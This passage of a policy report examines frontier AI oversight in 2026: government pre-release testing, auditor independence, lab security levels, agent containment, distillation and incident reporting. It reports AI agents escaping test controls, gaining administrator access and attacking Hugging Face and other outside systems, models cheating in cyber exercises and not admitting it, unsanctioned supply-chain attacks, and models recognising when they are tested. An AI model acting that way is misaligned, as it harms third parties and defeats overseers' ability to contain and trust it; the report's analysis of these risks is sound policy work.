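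Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Even an honest, well-staffed agency can enforce only the weakened law.

Politicians can compromise a regulator's independence too. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the institution that decides whether to pursue an American company also handles the EU's trade relations. Trade won't necessarily decide the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but a long, unexplained delay would be a reason to suspect its influence.

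CAISI's position is worse. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

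Some people see an advantage in CAISI being closer to the president, because it could bring the center more attention and money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more of both, perhaps because the company values competent testing or because it prefers an evaluator to a regulator. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. As long as CAISI doesn't publish its results, outsiders have no good way to tell whether that is happening.

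## What can government testing before release find, and what does it miss?

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that developers had still not released. The experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed strongly supported such outside checks. But a test lowers risk only if someone acts on the result. The public is hardly any safer if officials learn that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and the developer releases it unchanged.

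### The steps of a test

Developers keep adjusting a model until its release and often afterwards, so government testers who receive an early version can miss a capability that appears later. If they receive the final version, the developer has little time to fix what they find. In a voluntary scheme, the developer decides whether to submit anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

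Testers can find out whether a model's safeguards hold by testing the version customers will use. To learn what the model could do for someone who gets past those safeguards, they need access to a version without them. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A thorough test uses both versions, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none.

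Time limits what the testers can try. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 provides up to 30 days for testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90. Thirty days is enough to ask a model a long list of questions or set it hacking exercises. It is probably too short for an experiment that compares what novices achieve in a laboratory with and without the model's help, because the testers would have to recruit and train new novices for each model.

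The dangers a government tests for also affect which experts and equipment it needs. Hacking tests need security specialists and computers, while biological tests need biologists and, for some questions, a laboratory. A government that tests only for hacking may approve a model that is mediocre at it without learning that the model is excellent at virology.

The developer needs the test results to fix the model, and officials need them to decide whether to intervene. Publishing the results lets outsiders check on both, although a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker.

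What happens after a bad result matters most when judging a country's testing. The developer might do nothing, fix the model voluntarily, or have to delay release until the testers are satisfied. A strong arrangement defines in advance which results are unacceptable and gives a named official the power to hold the model back.

### Three arrangements compared

CAISI works through agreements with developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that the two older ones continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Staff from across the government can take part in the tests, and some tests can happen in classified facilities.

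A month later, the executive order created a second way for the US government to get access to models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on classified tests of cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

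The UK's AISI also tests models by agreement.

| Step | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Those that participating developers provide, before or after release | Those above a classified cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Those that developers provide, and open-weight models |
| What access? | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | On terms the White House has not published | For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the cyber filters off |
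| How long? | As agreed with the developer | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As agreed with the developer |
| Which dangers? | Risks to national security | Cyber capabilities | Cyberattacks and unsanctioned behaviour, among others |
| Who sees the result? | The government and the developer; officials paused public reports in June | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | The government and the developer; AISI publishes some findings |
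| What if it is bad? | The developer may fix the model | The order gives no power to block it | The developer may fix the model |

None of the three gives the testers the power to stop a release. The EU AI Office has that power but has not yet used it.

### What can the executive order achieve?

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It could still make cyberattacks less likely, because trusted partners get a model before the public does. A bank or a power company could use that time to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool.

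The AI Security Institute's tests give some idea of how long such a head start could last. Two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a developer never releases a dangerous model to the public, defenders may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

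A head start helps much less against biological weapons. A software company can distribute a patch within days, while developing a vaccine and giving it to a population takes far longer. The order's threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger is biological might not qualify for the process.

Developers cannot train a model to pass secret tests, and publishing the hacking tests might show attackers what to attempt. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that secrecy also means developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. This makes it harder to prepare safeguards early.

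The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra review would take time and money, but it seems worthwhile for a judgement that so few people can examine.

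The White House has also kept the framework secret. Officials finished it in August and planned to show it only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October it was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The cyber tests may need to be secret, but there seems to be less reason to hide how many days officials get or who receives their findings.

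### Is it a licence in practice?

Some observers think the government already decides when powerful models come out, whatever the order says. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument most fully. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, previewed it to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

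People across the political spectrum support the argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a preapproval regime that is involuntary in practice. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee reasons that the Anthropic case alone might have been special treatment, but that the OpenAI case showed an industry-wide policy.

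Companies will probably find it hard to refuse a government request to test their models. A developer that has just seen the government remove a competitor's product has a strong reason to agree. If so, American tests do have a consequence, and a country's arrangements can be stronger than its laws suggest.

However, both cases happened before officials had finished the framework, so they show what the government did during a month of improvising rather than how the process works now. OpenAI's twelve-day wait lowered the risk if OpenAI used it to fix a dangerous weakness or its partners used it to patch their systems, but it achieved little if officials mainly needed the time to decide who was in charge.

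A licence normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal. Without them, a developer doesn't know which test result would delay its model, and officials can allow the release of a dangerous model without anyone noticing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. That would make the consequences of a test result more predictable if the courts could act quickly and had judges or advisers who understood the evidence.

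### What have the tests found?

AISI's published work shows that testers can find serious problems. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models in one set of cybersecurity exercises had cheated, and that most did not admit it when questioned. Cheating is worrying in a system that companies want to trust with real work. It also makes test scores less reliable, because a model that uses a forbidden shortcut may look better at hacking than it is.

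During AISI's own tests, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real systems and people, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After these incidents, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

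The incident showed AISI something about the models that a safer test might have missed. But a government should not cause a loss of control while testing for it. The pause also shows that testing capacity can disappear for weeks just when it is needed.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attempt supply-chain attacks during a cybersecurity exercise that did not call for them. These attacks reach a target by compromising software or services that the target relies on. Another AI system simulated every computer and response in the exercise, so nothing the model did could affect the real world. AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block unsanctioned cyber activity.

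In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The result shows what the model attempts without filters. It does not show how often the released product would attempt such attacks, or whether they would succeed against real defences.

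There is much less public evidence on whether developers fix what government testers find. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements, but CAISI's reports are on hold, so outsiders can't count the improvements. AISI's comparison of successive models is one way to check. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so it knew by then that its models could attack outside systems during a test. Yet the next model it released had a stronger tendency to do so. OpenAI's filters may stop most of the resulting attacks, but they wouldn't remove the tendency, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

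A government could produce better evidence by publishing a short record of each test that lists the number of serious findings, how many of them the developer fixed before release, and the result of a second test. Attackers would learn very little from these records.

### Who should choose the auditor?

Governments lack the staff to test everything, so private auditors will do some of the work. Six companies have promised to hire such auditors under the White House Accord, which will make each company the client of the firm that judges it. The auditors have no set deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

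Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 plants into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

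In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report or replace an auditor for reporting honestly. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution.

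For AI, the equivalent of a reading just below the limit would be a report that a model falls just short of a dangerous capability. Even an honest auditor could write one, because testers must decide how hard to push a model and when to stop, and someone who hopes for another contract next year may stop a little early.

The Illinois law that begins in 2028 addresses part of this problem by limiting financial ties between developer and auditor. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, so it can legally switch to a more lenient firm the following year. The Gujarat experiment suggests going further by having developers pay into a central fund, a public body assign auditors, and a government institute repeat some of the auditors' tests.

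The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements, or whether the repeat measurements would work without random assignment. Pollution is also easier to audit than the risks of an AI model, because a second team can measure the same chimney. Competent teams can honestly disagree about how much a model would help a terrorist. There may also be too few firms able to test a frontier model for random assignment to make much difference. A government short of auditors could still start with the central fund and the repeat tests.

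The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to have consequences. If auditors report truthfully to a government that cannot or will not respond, a developer has much less reason to change its model.

### What does a good result prove?

One clear example of dangerous behaviour in a test is enough to show that a model is dangerous. A model that passes every test could still be dangerous, because the behaviour may appear only in response to a request that nobody tried.

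Suppose testers try 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If people send the model a million such requests a year, up to 3,000 could succeed. To lower that maximum to 30, the testers would need to try about 100,000 requests and see no failures.

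Even this calculation is too favourable, because attackers look for weak points and share what works rather than choosing requests at random. Capabilities can also grow after the test, when users connect the model to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. A good result therefore has to expire, and a state that tests a model only once may be relying on outdated information.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

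Testing is still useful. A thousand refusals are stronger evidence of safety than ten, and a test that finds a danger shows that the danger is real. But a test that finds none should make officials only somewhat more confident, and they should keep the safeguards and monitoring they would have wanted without it.

### Models that developers never release

Most of these arrangements schedule testing relative to a model's release date. If a developer's staff use a new model for six months before release and the government receives it for the last 30 days, no official examines it during the first five months, although the risks of theft and loss of control are already present.

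This gap may be growing. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said many employees no longer thought such models could be safely released. Some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

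The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common these fears are among employees. The evidence that the unreleased models are powerful and can do harm is firmer. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

If developers keep their strongest models internal, tests required only before release will never cover the models that most need testing. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it does much less to prevent theft or loss of control, and it gives the company sole use of a very powerful tool. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

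The American arrangements allow some earlier testing. CAISI has already examined unreleased models, and under the executive order developers can ask about models still in development, though both are voluntary for developers. California's SB 53 also covers internal use, but only through the companies' own assessments.

A state could instead require a test before a developer's staff use a model widely, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Developers would object, with some justification, that they train many experimental models and change them constantly. CAISI could not examine them all on its present budget. The requirement could therefore apply only when a model clearly exceeds the developer's previous best at tasks such as hacking, biology or AI research. Officials would need regular reports from inside the company to know when this happened. Even then, the model might already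 have caused harm during training.

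## How much does laboratory security matter, and what can a state require?

A thief can steal a model even if its developer never releases it, and can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. If the thief is abroad, the state that regulates the developer cannot recall the copy and probably cannot stop the thief from running it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Someone who stole the model's weights could gain these capabilities, so restricting who may use such a model protects the public only as long as its weights are not stolen.

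In a hypothetical example, a state's rules on safeguards cut the risk that people misuse a model by 80%. If there is a 40% chance that someone steals the weights and uses them without safeguards, the rules work only in the other 60% of cases, so the expected reduction falls to 48%.

The risk also depends on who steals the model. A criminal group might sell it to anyone. A government would probably guard it, since few governments want terrorists to get help making a pathogen, but could use it for its own cyberattacks. The theft could also help that government catch up with the developer, which would give the developer more reason to skip safety work.

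### The five security levels

Most discussion of laboratory security uses the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. The researchers also identified 38 distinct ways of attacking and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

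| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
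| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterised the assessments and says RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

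The complaint about the exact level is reasonable, but it hardly affects the main conclusion. As Faisal notes, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer's safeguards do. A determined state could therefore probably steal the weights of a leading model today.

No law could change this quickly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of requirements for SL5, the top security level. It aims to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead. Requiring SL5 next month would in effect ban frontier training. A government could more usefully require SL3 now, with an outside check, and set dates for the higher levels.

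### Keeping agents in

The five levels concern the theft of weights. Developers also have to contain AI agents that they run on their own machines, often with plenty of computing power and some valid credentials.

The July breach of Hugging Face began with such agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and shared what they learned through unauthorised channels. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. By the time the company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An agent with that access might copy model weights, although OpenAI did not report that any did.

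Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside tester, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. Their instructions said that there was no connection. Irregular's involvement shows that even people who know a great deal about protecting weights can make this mistake. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. It had managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

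Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) maintains that the company's internal security played no part in the incidents. If so, a developer could reach SL5 and still let an agent attack a third party's computers from a poorly isolated test environment. A state that requires only protection against theft would not address this risk.

Some defences work against both AI agents and thieves. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for an agent to reach the internet and for a thief to send files out. Limiting connection speed also helps, because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 44 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about six months, so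 someone would have much longer to notice it. Such a limit would be more practical for a research cluster than for one that serves millions of customers.

Other defences are specific to agents. Anthropic has built a program that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to let the model try to break out, under close supervision, before the real test begins. These are Anthropic's own accounts, and nobody outside the company has yet shown how well the measures work. The need for them seems large. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though the count doesn't show how many were serious.

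### What the laws ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. The Code of Practice specifies what this involves. A company that signs it must state which attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It must also check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could get at unreleased weights, and guard against models copying themselves to outside machines. The Code's minimum is therefore close to SL3. A company must also prepare for attacks by foreign governments if it should expect them, and a company with a model like Mythos could hardly argue that it should not.

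California's SB 53 requires less, because it sets no minimum for the security that a developer's framework describes. It also counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a foreign state has copied its best model therefore need not report this as an incident if nobody has been hurt yet, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt. A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count the unauthorised removal of weights as an incident in itself, which seems clearly better.

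Without a legal minimum, companies will probably spend too little on security, since the public bears most of the danger from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. However, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work this year and paused most new features. A company can do this more easily if its competitors have to do the same.

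### What a developer cannot supply alone

A law can require a company to secure its laboratory, but above SL3 the company has to defend against a foreign intelligence service, and some of the necessary defences are available only to governments.

| Task | What a developer can do | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Check references, restrict access, monitor use | Searches of intelligence records and formal clearances |
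| Learning of attacks | Watch its own network and swap warnings with other companies | Secret intelligence about what foreign hackers are planning |
| Securing hardware | Buy better equipment and guard the site | Knowledge of how states tamper with equipment |
| Responding | Shut the attacker out and repair the damage | Arrests, sanctions and retaliation |

Developers are trying to narrow the gap by recruiting from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officers know how spies work, but they no longer have access to current files.

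Vetting also has to cover contractors, not only a company's own employees. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic closed the route within a day of learning of it.

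The Institute for Progress proposes that the White House coordinate defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies over two to three years, so that SL5 is at least available when developers need it. The work would cover hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. But agencies that vet a company's staff and watch its networks gain influence over it, which could make it easier for a government to misuse AI to entrench itself. A state that offers this help should therefore let a court or legislature see what its agencies do inside the company.

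### Capability can leave without the weights

In distillation, a company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, preferably using the reasoning behind them as well. The strong model may have learned to solve a type of problem through long and expensive trial and error, but the new model only has to imitate the solutions. Even perfect protection against weight theft would not prevent distillation, because the weights never leave the developer's building.

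In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes millions of requests since late 2024, many of them through intermediaries that hide where the customer is, and calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

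The agencies do not publish the evidence behind that last judgement. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those models existed. The claim can therefore only be true of later versions. The broader finding, that the companies took a great deal of material from American models, does not depend on that detail.

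Distillation is usually less dangerous than theft because the copy learns only from the original model's outputs. If the original refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the copy does not learn it from those answers. The copy does gain general skill in programming or reasoning, however, without inheriting the original's filters. If its developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use it. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot trained the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

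The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they find. Sharing matters because each company sees only part of a campaign. If an imitator spreads ten million questions evenly over five developers, with 2,000 accounts at each, every account sends only 1,000, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. A government can combine the companies' findings and assure them that sharing this information will not break competition law. The drawback of altering answers is that an honest customer whom the system mistakes for an imitator gets worse answers without knowing it.

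Training methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways they can leak, and notes that a competitor can pick up a useful idea from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Security can slow the spread of capabilities, but a state should not count on it to preserve a lead for many years.

### Does secrecy shut out the people who should check?

Tight security gives a developer a defensible reason to refuse access to outsiders. Independent testers want the strongest version of a model with its safeguards off, which is also the version a thief would want. The worry about testers has some basis, since Anthropic's July incidents and those at the UK's AI Security Institute happened in other organisations' test environments.

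But a tester rarely needs a copy of the weights. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated how the models behaved in OpenAI's July breach and published their own report. Anthropic has discussed giving METR all the transcripts from its own incidents and letting it question the models. Both arrangements let outsiders study a model that stays on the developer's machines.

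Anthropic's current rules for testers, such as no internet access by default, are mostly sensible. But they could make tests less realistic, and the company being tested wrote them. A state could instead license a small number of testers, vet their staff and set the security rules itself. A developer could then no longer turn away a licensed tester by calling it a security risk.

The same approach would help with security itself. Whether Anthropic has reached SL3 is hard to settle because the people who assessed it had no inside access. An inspector with full access could report the security level to the regulator, and the public could learn it without learning how the defences work.

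### What if similar weights are already public?

Strictly guarding a model is pointless if anyone can download one that is just as good. The security commitment in the EU's Code therefore does not apply to a model that is less capable than one with public weights. OpenAI expects that open models will soon match the abilities of the models that escaped in July.

For the most capable models, however, security protects the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. A thief who takes a new model on the day of its release eliminates that lead, which the AI Security Institute measured at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The loss is larger for unreleased models, which are further ahead. If open-weight developers keep up partly by distilling closed models, poor protection against distillation is one reason the lead is so short.

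A state could instead prevent model weights from being made public, as the forecasters in the biorisk study assumed, but that has drawbacks. In a working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) argues that people need open-weight models from developers they can trust, because a model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously and nobody knows how to rule this out. That is a good reason to publish models whose dangers are modest and well tested, but a much weaker reason to publish one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

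Tampering would also remain a risk even if an equally capable model were free to download. An intruder who can change a developer's model, rather than only copy it, could endanger hospitals and power companies by planting a hidden behaviour in a system they use every day.

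## What must developers disclose, and who can act on it?

If an intruder plants a hidden behaviour in a model, the developer may be the first to find out, and the hospitals that use the model can't protect themselves until it tells someone. Disclosure lowers the risk only if the information reaches a person who understands it, has the power to act and still has time. It can leave a developer through four main channels:

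- Public reports include safety frameworks and accounts of a model's risks. Anyone can criticise them, and customers, investors and legislators can respond, but few of these readers can do anything quickly.
- Confidential reports to government can contain details that would help an attacker or a competitor. They are useful if the officials who read them can intervene or alert someone who can.
- Incident and near-miss reports describe something that went wrong or almost did. A regulator can investigate the cause, and other developers can fix the same weakness if somebody warns them.
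- Protected disclosures come from employees, whom the law shields from retaliation. An attorney general or a company's board may learn from them what managers would rather keep quiet.

### What triggers an incident report?

The table compares the duties in three laws. New York's do not apply until January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | Nearly the same as California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
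| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered, in similar terms | Disputed if the model has never been on the EU market |
| Redaction | Published documents may omit trade secrets and security details, with a reason | Similar | Published summaries may omit sensitive details, but the AI Office sees the full framework |

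According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the EU's definition of a serious incident fits AI models badly because legislators wrote it for finished systems and never adapted it. Of the harms it lists, only harm to property could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

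OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

California's law covers internal models, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The EU's rules probably cover a serious cyberattack that injures nobody, but they may not apply to a model that the developer has never sold in Europe. An attack on another company could therefore fall outside both laws if it injured nobody and involved only internal models. The Hugging Face breach was close to such a case. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and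 the clearest link to the EU market was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun.

Californian officials may learn little even when a developer reports an incident. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The law gives Cal OES no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, so officials may learn that a model escaped but not how.

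LawAI recommends requiring developers to report certain events even if no one is hurt, including theft of unreleased weights, a model's escape from its controls and an autonomous cyberattack. It also recommends requiring reports of near misses and letting Cal OES compel testimony and examine the systems involved. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

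Requiring developers to report listed, observable events seems better than asking them to judge whether an incident "materially" raised catastrophic risk, since they have an interest in the answer. But with a longer list, a company that looks hard for incidents has more to report than one that doesn't. LawAI would therefore require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

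Britain has strong government testers, but its reporting requirements are less clear. After the Hugging Face breach, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements existed and whether he thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### What did California learn in the first year?

Outsiders don't yet know what developers reported under SB 53 in 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027, and the public version will contain only anonymised totals.

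Since the definition left out the Hugging Face breach, the total could be very low or even zero, and a low total would be poor evidence that the year was safe.

Officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, which only staff with a specific need to know are allowed to read. But developers have to summarise only the assessments they choose to carry out. A company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly, as LawAI points out. SB 53 also doesn't authorise Cal OES to share these summaries, so an official who finds something alarming may struggle to pass it to an agency that can act.

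LawAI suggests that technical staff press their employers to promise in their safety frameworks that they will provide detailed summaries. SB 53 would then require the companies to keep that promise, at least until they changed the frameworks.

Outsiders can criticize public reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use that had weaknesses in its sample size, questions and framing.

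The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

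The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's policy uses an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold for extra concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

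### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR learned this through unusually deep access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

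METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. That range matters to anyone deciding how quickly to prepare, because a year would bring as much progress as about sixteen months at the old pace if the low figure is right, and as much as three years if the high one is. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

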